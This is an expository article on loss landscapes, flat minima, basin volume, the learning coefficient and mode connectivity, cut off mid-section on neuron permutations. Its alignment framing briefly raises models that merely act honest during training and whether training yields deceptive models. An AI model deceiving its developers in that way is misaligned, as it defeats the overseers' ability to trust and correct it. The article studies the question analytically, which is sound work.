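# Flat minima, loss basins and mode connectivity in arguments about AI alignment

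## Loss landscapes, flat minima and the size of a basin

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training is the search for good values of them. Each setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight, so a network with two weights has a plane for its parameter space and a language model with a billion weights has a space of a billion dimensions. Every point has a loss, a number that measures the network's error on the training data. Researchers often picture loss as height, which makes parameter space a landscape. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts at a random point and takes many small steps downhill, computing each one from a random part of the data. It ends near a minimum, a point from which no small change of the weights lowers the loss.

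Large networks have many minima with almost no loss, and two networks that agree on all the training data can behave quite differently on other inputs. The loss alone therefore does not determine which network training produces. This matters to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems with the aims their developers intended, because an honest model and a model that merely acts honest during training might reach the same loss. Some low-loss regions are far larger than others, and several alignment writers have argued that training will probably end in a large one. This argument requires a definition of "large", which is surprisingly hard to give.

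A model with only two weights, f(x) = θ₁·θ₂·x, shows most of the problem. If it is trained with squared error on a single example, with input x = 1 and target y = 1, the loss is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)². Any two weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly, such as (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (10, 0.1). These minima form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The network computes the same function, f(x) = x, at every point on it.

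### Two senses of "basin"

In most measurements of size, a basin is a connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below a chosen threshold. The word can also mean the set of starting points from which training leads into that region, which is more clearly called the "region of attraction". Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish the two in a footnote to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, where they use "basin" for the region of attraction.

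The two can differ enormously. In the two-weight model, at a loss threshold of 0.0001, the basin is a thin strip along the curve. Its region of attraction is half the plane: if the steps are very small, every start with θ₁ + θ₂ above zero ends on the positive branch. A huge region of attraction can drain into a tiny basin, so evidence about the size of one is not yet evidence about the other. (The "basin of corrigibility" in the alignment literature is a claim about an agent's preferences, namely that an agent roughly willing to accept correction would help to make itself more so, and not about its weights.)

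### Flat minima and short descriptions

Interest in wide low-loss regions goes back to the computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their article "Flat Minima" (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large, connected region of parameter space where the error hardly changes. They had already given the reasoning in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. A sharp minimum works only if the weights have nearly their exact values, so describing the network takes many bits per weight. Around a flat minimum, the weights can be rounded coarsely without loss, so fewer bits are enough. By the principle of minimum description length, a network with a shorter description should generalise better, meaning perform better on new data, because it has less room to memorise the noise in its training set.

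Their algorithm turned this into a penalty. They imagined a box around each acceptable setting of the weights, with each edge parallel to one weight's axis and as long as the tolerable error allowed. A longer edge means that the weight can be specified less precisely, and so with fewer bits. The algorithm minimised the training error plus a multiple of B, the number of bits needed to specify the weights. B is minus the sum of the logarithms of the half-edge lengths. In practice it depends on the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, so the algorithm penalises weights for which small changes alter the output.

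In the first test, which was tiny, the network had to learn from 200 noisy points whether a point's x-coordinate was above zero. No method can misclassify fewer than 9.27 per cent of points on this task. Ten networks with ordinary training exceeded that minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and ten trained with the new penalty exceeded it by at most 0.25. The true rule is a single cut-off, which suits a method that prunes away spare weights. Researchers still dispute whether flatness predicts generalisation in large networks. In *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, Chen et al. (2026) argue that flatness instead tracks how far a network compresses its internal representations.

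### From curvature to volume

To put a number on the size of a basin, start with one direction. Near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises as ½hd², where d is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature, that is, the second derivative. It reaches a threshold ε at the distance √(2ε/h). A network with N weights has an N-by-N matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, whose N eigenvalues are the curvatures in N perpendicular directions. To this approximation the basin is an ellipsoid, and its volume is

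V ≈ C · (2ε)^(N/2) / √(det H),

where C is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions and det H, the determinant, is the product of all the curvatures. Volume is thus proportional to one over the square root of the determinant.

In a network with N weights, a minimum twice as wide as another in every direction has curvatures a quarter as large, a Hessian determinant smaller by a factor of 4^N, and a volume larger by a factor of 2^N. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, present this as the basis of the case for volume. With ten weights, the volume ratio is 1,024. With a million weights, 1 per cent of extra width in each direction multiplies the volume by a number more than 4,300 digits long. If training responds to volume at all, it is hard to see what other preference could outweigh ratios this large.

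For squared error the Hessian takes a simple form wherever the fit is perfect. Differentiating (f − y)² twice gives two terms, 2∇f∇fᵀ and 2(f − y)∇²f. At zero loss f equals y, so the second term vanishes, and adding up over the training examples leaves

H = 2 · Σ ggᵀ,

where g is the output gradient on one example, the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight, and ggᵀ is the outer product of that list with itself. Curvature at a perfect fit therefore measures one thing, how strongly the outputs on the training data respond to the weights. It also follows that a network with one output and n training examples has at most n curved directions. If it has more weights than that, and modern networks usually do, some eigenvalues are zero, the determinant is zero and the formula returns an infinite volume.

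In the two-weight model, the output gradient is (θ₂, θ₁), and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2(θ₁² + θ₂²). The zero eigenvalue is for the direction along the curve of minima. The other eigenvalue, the curvature across the curve, is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With a loss threshold of 0.0001, the strip is 0.014 wide at the first point and 0.002 wide at the second. The strip's actual volume is infinite, as it is in the approximation, because its area is about 0.046 between θ₁ = 1 and θ₁ = 10, and it gains the same area with each further tenfold increase in θ₁.

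### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that real architectures have the same problem. Many networks use rectified units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying the input to such a unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. If we multiply all the weights of one layer by α and divide the next layer's by α, the network therefore computes exactly the same function. The step from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is this operation with α = 10.

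Dinh and colleagues proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers has a basin of infinite volume, whatever loss threshold defines the basin. When the layers are equally large, the proof works by repeatedly rescaling a small box of nearly constant loss. The copies have equal volume and do not overlap, so their total volume grows without limit. Raw volume therefore can't distinguish between these minima. Curvature is no better a measure, because any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has a counterpart that computes the same function but whose largest curvature is arbitrarily high. In deeper networks, rescaling can increase many curvatures at once. They add that a change of coordinates on parameter space can make flat minima sharp and sharp minima flat without changing the functions the network computes.

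The theorems concern which minima exist, and they leave open whether SGD reaches the sharp ones that compute the same function as flat ones. In the two-weight model it mostly won't, because very small training steps preserve the difference θ₁² − θ₂², so a run that starts with two weights of similar size cannot drift out to (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues also accept that, among the minima standard training finds, the flatter ones had tended to generalise better. But the theorems do show that curvature in raw parameter space is not a property of the function a network has learned. A network with a curvature of 200 is not necessarily worse than one with a curvature of 4, since the two may compute the same function.

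Rescaling doesn't change some measures in the simple case. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's count of bits comes to about 15.3 at both points, because one weight needs ten times more precision and the other ten times less. Fan and colleagues measure the part of a basin that straight lines from the minimum can reach, and they calculate that in this model its area is the same all along the curve. Rescaling stretches one axis and shrinks the other by the same factor, so areas stay the same. These effects cancel only if the two layers have the same number of weights, which they seldom do. By Dinh and colleagues' formula, rescaling multiplies volumes by α^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers.

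### Replies to the objection

The most common reply is to measure each change in a weight relative to the size of the weights. If θ₁ changes by a fraction a and θ₂ by a fraction b in the two-weight model, the loss becomes ((1 + a)(1 + b) − 1)². The original weights no longer appear in this expression, so the curvature is 4 at every point of the curve. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, proposed a measure free of the known dependence on scale. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two others, Relative Flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm, which also stay the same when layers are rescaled. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) objects that such fixes cover only the rescaling of whole layers. Rectified networks can also be rescaled one unit at a time.

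Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, goes further and treats all settings connected by a symmetry as a single point before measuring flatness. The two-weight model then has one coordinate, the product p = θ₁θ₂, with loss (p − 1)² and curvature 2. This removes the ambiguity between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which are now the same point. But the definition still needs a rule for distances between the merged points, and the symmetry does not determine one. If the coordinate is p³ instead of p, for example, the curvature at the minimum is 2/9.

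*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) stresses that the choice of rule for distance matters more than invariance. Any explicit rule gives a curvature that stays the same under a change of coordinates, provided the rule is changed along with them. But the choice of rule can determine whether flat or sharp minima are preferable. If the aim were to estimate the best weights, with ordinary straight-line distance as the error, sharp minima would be preferable, because the data pin them down more exactly. For generalisation, Shoham and colleagues propose measuring distance by how much the loss on individual examples changes. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) argues for using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities shift when the weights change.

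Scherlis and Belrose avoid infinite volumes by weighting each part of parameter space by the probability that the initialisation distribution assigns to it. The size of a low-loss region is then the probability that a random draw of the weights lands inside it, which is at most 1. Training starts from a random draw, usually from a Gaussian distribution, and such a draw practically never contains a weight a million times the typical size. If both weights of the small model are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 0.13 per cent of draws land in the strip around the positive branch at the threshold of 0.0001. Hardly any land near (10, 0.1), where the probability density is lower than at (1, 1) by a factor of roughly 10²¹.

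This is a sensible fix, and it is better suited than raw volume to the question of what training will find. But the answer now depends on the distribution, and weights can grow during training, so a network may end up somewhere that looks improbable only because its weights are large.

### The learning coefficient

Shoham and colleagues also note that the rescaling argument holds only if rescaling leaves the loss exactly unchanged, which is not the case under weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights. The squared weights sum to 2 at (1, 1) and to about 100 at (10, 0.1), so with weight decay the second point is no longer a minimum. They recommend measuring flatness by summing h/(h + c) over all curvatures h, where c is the strength of the decay. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its curvature is well above c and nearly 0 if it is well below. With c = 0.01, the sum is 0.998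 at (1, 1) and 1.000 at (10, 0.1). As c goes to zero, the sum approaches the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of curved directions and is unaffected by rescaling.

The learning coefficient refines that count. It comes from singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's account of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε falls, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as the limit of ε · d(log V)/dε as ε goes to zero. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the basin is broader.

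In a model with one weight θ, a loss of θ² stays below ε on an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. A loss of θ⁴ stays below ε on an interval of width 2ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼. At ε = 0.0001 the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. At ε = 0.00000001 they are 0.0002 and 0.02, so the second interval has gone from 10 times as wide as the first to 100 times. The Hessian at the minimum can't distinguish θ⁴ from a loss that never rises, because the second derivative is zero in both cases.

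Where every direction is either quadratic or perfectly flat, λ is half the number of curved directions, so it is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). In other cases λ can exceed half the rank of the Hessian. For example, if the two-weight model is retrained with the target y = 0, the minima are the two axes of the plane. Where the axes cross, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has rank 0, but λ is still ½.

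Training never reaches the limit of vanishing ε, and at the losses it does reach, the exponent can appear different from its limiting value. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a loss c²w² + w⁴ with a very small c. The quartic term sets the width at coarse thresholds, where the exponent is close to ¼, but the quadratic term dominates at fine enough thresholds and the exponent rises to ½. They propose fixing a threshold to suit the question, and call the right choice an open problem. The exponent also leaves out the constant in front of ε^λ. For example, the strip is seven times as wide at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), though λ is the same. Scherlis and Belrose want to compare largely unrelated networks, so they estimate the volume itself.

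## The view that training favours large basins

The size of a basin matters to alignment arguments only if it affects which solutions training finds. The volume hypothesis is that, among solutions with equally low loss, training tends to find those that fill more of parameter space. If this is right, a network's architecture largely determines which solution is selected, because it determines how much of parameter space each function occupies. SGD would have little influence on the choice beyond lowering the loss.

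Chiang and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis, but Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had published the most extensive evidence for it a year earlier, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). They compared two ways of obtaining a network that makes no errors on its training data. One is to train it with SGD from a random start. The other is to draw weights at random repeatedly and keep only the draws that fit. Under the second procedure, the probability of a function is its share of the volume that fits the data.

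In their main experiment, they trained a network to sort 10,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection into odd and even. They repeated the training a million times and recorded each run's answers on 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, yet a few tens of them made up 90 per cent of the outcomes under both SGD and random draws. The two procedures had 913 sets in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random draws.

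Mingard and colleagues point out that the probability that SGD reaches a function is the size of that function's region of attraction. The experiment therefore compares the two senses of "basin" directly, and here they roughly agree. Its weak point is that the distribution for random draws is approximate. Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the distribution with a Gaussian process, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

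### A strong and a weak form

Scherlis and Belrose separate two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at the weights θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) · e^(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the density of the initialisation distribution and L is the training loss. Nothing else about training matters. If two regions have the same loss, their odds are exactly the ratio of their volumes, weighted by ρ.

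Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. One variant of SGD, which adds suitable noise to every step, samples from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary training also distributes the weights differently from the posterior within a single basin. Along a direction with curvature h, training with very small steps shrinks the distance from the minimum like e^(−ht), where t is training time. If one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 4, the posterior is twice as wide in the first direction as in the second, leaving the prior aside. But if training begins from a round cloud of starting points, the cloud becomes about 20 times as wide in the first direction as in the second after one unit of time, and about 400 times as wide after two. The randomness of SGD would correct this if it were equally strong in all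 directions, but it is stronger in the steep ones.

The weak version, which they call the basin volume hypothesis, drops any claim about where in a basin the weights end up. EleutherAI, the research group to which both belong, puts it in terms of odds: the odds of converging to region A rather than region B are roughly the ratio of their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose find this reasonable because it needs much less from the optimiser. Random initialisation spreads the starting points fairly across basins, and the optimiser only has to lower the loss from wherever it starts. They write the log odds as a sum:

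log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (mean density in A / mean density in B),

where the density is the probability that training has piled up per unit of volume. At the start of training the second term is zero. The hypothesis needs it only to stay smaller than the first. Since volumes can differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, training could be very unfair between basins without changing the outcome.

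The weak version could still fail, because a small basin can have a large region of attraction. If training leads from 90 per cent of starting points to a low-loss interval of width 0.01, and from the rest to one of width 0.1, it will usually end in the narrow interval even though the other is ten times as wide. The weak version is an empirical claim that, in real networks, large low-loss regions also have large regions of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the starting regions themselves, which would test the claim almost directly, but they leave this to future work.

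### Why training might respond to breadth

Bayesian inference trades accuracy against breadth, and the trade-off has a simple formula. Let n be the number of training examples and L the average loss per example at the bottom of a basin. The posterior weights each point by e^(−n · loss). Points whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum therefore count for almost nothing, and the volume that does count shrinks like n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient. The basin's total weight is about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is

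nL + λ ln n,

and the basin with the lower total is the more probable. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the formula to show that a simpler solution can beat a more accurate one.

Suppose an accurate solution has L = 0.010 and λ = 100, and a broader one has L = 0.011 and λ = 50. With 100,000 examples, nL + λ ln n is about 2,151 for the accurate solution and 1,676 for the broader one, so the broader solution is more probable under the posterior by a factor of e⁴⁷⁶. With a million examples the totals are about 11,382 and 11,691, and the accurate solution is far more probable. The two are equally probable when 0.001n = 50 ln n, at about 670,000 examples. Each new example adds 0.001 to the broader solution's disadvantage in loss, while its advantage in breadth grows only with the logarithm of n.

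This is a result about Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the most probable weights. They cite one suggestive experiment, in which Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in their input. SGD first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later converged to one with a higher λ, much as the posterior would if n were growing. But n is fixed during a training run, and Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, decline to equate n with training time. In their account, λ ranks the basins, and the optimiser's dynamics determine when, if ever, a network moves from one to another.

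Step size provides a more mechanical reason, which requires no Bayesian assumptions. Along a direction with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. In the two-weight model f(x) = θ₁·θ₂·x, the minimum at (1, 1) has a curvature of 4, so each step reduces the distance to 0.6 of its previous value. The minimum at (10, 0.1) has a curvature of about 200, so each step overshoots it and leaves the weights 19 times as far away on the other side. Training can't settle at this minimum, even though the loss there is zero.

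Real networks reach this limit. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset raises the largest curvature to 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability. SGD usually stabilises at a lower curvature. Its noise is also strongest in the steepest directions, which makes it more likely to leave a sharp minimum than a flat one.

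The limit differs from a preference for volume because it restricts only the largest curvature, while volume depends on the product of all of them. By the ellipsoid formula, a minimum with one curvature of 30 and 999 curvatures of 0.01 has about 10¹⁴⁹⁸ times the volume of a minimum with 1,000 curvatures of 10, but only the second is stable at η = 0.1. The rescaling objection applies here too, since the limit rules out the point (10, 0.1) but not the function f(x) = x. The limit rules out a function only if every setting of the weights that computes it is too sharp. This happens in the two-weight model if the target is 6 instead of 1, because the flattest minimum then has a curvature of 24 and gradient descent with η = 0.1 cannot settle on any minimum.

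### Trained networks against random ones

If volume determines the outcome of training, networks found by drawing random weights until one fits the data should generalise about as well as trained networks. Chiang and colleagues tested this prediction on small image tasks, calling the random procedure "guess and check", and reported that the two kinds of network generalised about equally well at equal normalised loss.

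Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guessing. Weights that large make the network's outputs extreme, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the decision boundary, and training stalls with some images barely across it. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class the network picks.

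Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalised better after SGD but not after guessing, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks did worse under both methods, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

The number of guesses needed grows quickly, however. A classifier that tosses a coin for each image fits 16 labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion, and the experiments stopped at 32 examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, replaced guessing with a method from statistical physics, on networks of up to a million weights. They estimated the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance, as Zhang (2022) had done for a toy problem with points on a spiral in *Correlation between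 entropy and generalizability in a neural network*. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the settings that make up most of the low-loss volume generally outperform the ones SGD finds, most clearly in narrow networks, which is close to the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the second group had used far more training data, and they tested amounts in between. Each weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so they can measure volume by counting settings of the weights. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. To estimate how many settings have a given training and test accuracy, their program takes a random walk, flipping a few weights at a time, in runs of up to 645 hours. It keeps a running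 estimate of the count for every pair of accuracies. At each step it raises the current pair's estimate, and it is less likely to accept moves towards pairs with high estimates. When the walk spends about equal time on all pairs, the estimates give the relative counts.

The test accuracies below are for the smallest network on MNIST, with all ten digits as classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training data.

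| Training examples | Random | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling falls from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, and that of SGD from 27.4 to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that both earlier groups were right about their own conditions. With few examples, the settings that fit the data vary widely, and training finds unusually good ones. As the data grow, the settings that fit cluster around a narrow range of test accuracies, and a typical one comes closer in accuracy to those found by training.

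This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The gap narrowed between 30 and 300 examples in all six combinations of network and dataset, but between 300 and 600 the gap to SGD widened in three of them. Measuring the gap in percentage points also exaggerates the trend, because gaps tend to shrink as accuracies rise. A random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by full-batch gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600, though the ratio against SGD falls from 1.6 to 1.4. Random sampling did not match training at any training-set size tested, so the claim that it eventually does still depends on Yang and colleagues' work. Pakman and colleagues also stress that binary networks differ from the usual kind.

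### The volumes of individual basins

Random sampling measures the combined volume of all solutions of a given quality. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume of the region around one trained network. They move away from the network in a random direction until its output probabilities have shifted by a small fixed amount, record the distance r, and repeat for many directions. In a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N. Weighting the volume by the initialisation distribution gives the probability that a random initialisation falls in the region. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, that probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000.

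The raw estimate is almost certain to be far too low, often by millions of orders of magnitude. For example, a region with 1,000 dimensions might extend 10 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the rest. A random direction mixes all the axes, so the short ones typically limit the distance to the edge to about 1.4 units. A ball with the same volume as the region would have a radius of about 3.2 units, so in 1,000 dimensions the typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵². Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using statistics that common optimisers already keep. They show that large overestimates are extremely unlikely, so their figures are reliable lower bounds, but they don't know how close these are to the true volumes.

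In their main test, they trained one image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the normal way, and another, "poisoned" one with an extra loss term that rewarded errors on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse. Its estimated volume ended up smaller than the normal network's, as the hypothesis predicts for a solution that normal training doesn't find. But its volume had been larger for much of training, and fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

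A smaller lower bound does not prove a smaller true volume, although it helps that the order was the same with and without the correction for flat directions. In a less encouraging follow-up, EleutherAI trained networks with different depths and activation functions on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and found that local volume poorly predicted how they learned. For instance, networks with two common activation functions had similar volumes, but more of those with one function went on to generalise.

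Fan and colleagues found a more serious problem with the idea that large basins generalise well. They trained networks on different amounts of MNIST, from 60 images to 60,000, and measured all the basins using the loss on the 60 images alone. Every network fits those 60. The networks trained only on them had by far the largest basins and a test accuracy of about 67.5 per cent, while those trained on all 60,000 had much smaller basins and reached 97.7 per cent. So the loss landscape for 60 images contains solutions that generalise very well, but they are sharp, and training on those images alone did not find them. More data help because they shrink the large basins that generalise poorly faster than the ones that generalise well, until one of the latter is the largest left.

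This supports the volume hypothesis as a prediction of what training finds, because on MNIST and three other image datasets, training found a larger basin than those of networks trained on more data. It undermines the further inference that a large basin is a good one. Flatness still has some value when the data are held fixed. Fan and colleagues found that an optimiser designed to seek flat minima reached larger basins and slightly better accuracy, and that adding about 3 per cent of mislabelled images made basins noticeably smaller. But the improvement in accuracy was small compared with the gain from more data, which came with sharper minima.

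In two other tasks, modular arithmetic and sorting points on a spiral, training on the larger datasets sometimes found basins that were smaller than available alternatives. Fan and colleagues reply that many small basins can together be larger than a few large ones. This is true, and the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. But the reply makes the hypothesis very hard to refute unless someone also counts the basins.

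Modular arithmetic is also the classic setting for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Fan and colleagues saw basin volume shrink steadily as test accuracy rose. Cullen and colleagues describe the same transition as a move to a basin with a lower λ. Both findings can be correct, because λ describes only the limit of small loss thresholds and Fan and colleagues used a fixed threshold. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers a third description, in which optimisers "cool" the weights too fast and trap them in poor minima, although the good solutions have more volume. On that account, volume does not predict which solutions training finds during much of the run.

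Nobody has yet run a comparable test on a large model. Pakman and colleagues' biggest network has 151,862 binary weights. Pythia 31M is the largest network in any of these volume measurements, but Scherlis and Belrose only tracked its volume through training and did not compare it with an alternative solution. Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether the pattern they found in images also appears in language modelling.

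## The view that the path of training decides, and what mode connectivity shows

According to the volume hypothesis, the details of a training run matter little because nearly every run ends in one of the large low-loss regions. The rival view is that chance events early in training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, determine which kind of solution a network reaches. Path dependence is how much the final network depends on the course of training, in addition to the data and architecture. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers it central to predicting whether training will produce deceptive models.

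Much of the evidence comes from testing whether a low-loss path joins the different points in parameter space where two training runs ended. The existence of such a path, which may be curved, is called mode connectivity. If there is no such path, the two runs ended in separate regions.

### Low-loss curves between trained networks

Before 2018 the minima looked isolated. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a useless network, because the loss climbs steeply along the straight line between them. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, looked for a way around. They held the two trained networks w₁ and w₂ fixed and joined them by a curve with one free point θ, which is itself a full setting of the weights:

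φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w₂.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from w₁ to w₂ and bends towards θ. At each step they picked a random t, computed the training loss of the network at φ(t), and moved θ slightly to lower it. Repeating this lowers the average loss along the curve.

They tried this on several designs of image classifier. The table gives the training loss, including a small penalty on large weights, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

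| Network and data | Trained networks | Highest on straight line | Highest on curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

In the middle of the straight line, VGG-16 misclassifies 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, which is no better than guessing. On the curve, its test error never exceeds 7.01 per cent. The curves are also not much longer than the straight lines, at roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times the length for the networks with lengths in the table.

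Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found the same thing independently, using a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained networks. Each intermediate network then moved downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it could not slide to either end. After each move they spaced the networks evenly again, and from time to time they added more where the loss between two neighbours was still high. Finding a path this way takes about as much computation as training the network once.

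They connected ten trained networks for each of several designs. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.0005 at the trained networks and peaked at 0.0026 on average along the paths between them, while the test error rose only from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3. The loss rose more on CIFAR-100, where one ResNet went from 0.043 to 0.298, and in small, shallow networks. Barriers shrank as networks became deeper and wider.

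Adding units to a network can connect solutions that were separated by high loss. In the two-weight model f(x) = θ₁·θ₂·x, any path between the two branches of perfect solutions, for instance from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), must pass through a point where θ₁ is zero, and there the loss is 1. Suppose we add a second hidden unit, so that f(x) = (θ₁θ₂ + θ₃θ₄)·x, and start with both of its weights at zero. The first unit's weights can shrink to zero while the second unit's weights grow, with the two products always adding up to 1. The first unit's weights can then both become negative while the second unit's weights return to zero. The loss is zero throughout. Draxler and colleagues explain their results by this kind of redundancy, in which a spare neuron stands in for another while that neuron changes its role.

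"Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape" concludes that minima are better seen as points on one connected manifold than as the bottoms of separate valleys. This makes it hard to define "the basin" of a trained network. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the trained networks have a loss of about 0.016, and the loss along the paths between them peaks at about 0.032. At a threshold of 0.04, networks from different random starts therefore share a single basin, and the basin's volume cannot be used to predict which of them training will find.

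The networks along these curves also compute different functions, whereas rescaling could join (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without changing the function. Draxler and colleagues report that the sets of test images their deeper networks misclassify overlap by at most 70 per cent. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks along one path and got a test error of 21.03 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent when they averaged only the two ends. This could not happen if every point on the path computed the same function as one of the ends.

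Nearly all of this work used classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found low-loss paths for a small image generator and for a small model that matches images to captions. Moving all the layers at once failed, so they moved one network's layers towards the other's a few at a time and retrained briefly after each move.

### How early a run commits itself

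A straight line between two networks is a stricter test of connectivity than a curve, and it can help identify when in training two runs diverge. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along a path exceeds the value interpolated between the losses at its ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected when the straight line between them has almost no loss barrier.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network up to some step k and then copied it. They trained the copies to the end on the same data in different random orders, and measured the barrier between the results. If a barrier separates the trained copies, the order of later examples could still change the outcome after step k. If there is no barrier, the copies have stayed in one linearly connected region.

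Copies of a small network trained on MNIST had no barrier between them even when they separated at the very start. On CIFAR-10, the barrier vanished once the copies shared about 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5 per cent for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they had to share about 20 per cent for ResNet-50 and 16 per cent for Inception-v3. So the region is settled early, long before the loss stops improving. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) repeated the test and found the same rapid fall in the barrier.

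This is good evidence that something is decided early. It is less clear whether what is decided matters, because the regions might contain the same functions.

### Barriers that come from labelling

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. If we swap two of them and swap their outgoing weights to match, the network moves to a different point in parameter space but computes exactly the same function. A layer of 512 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways.

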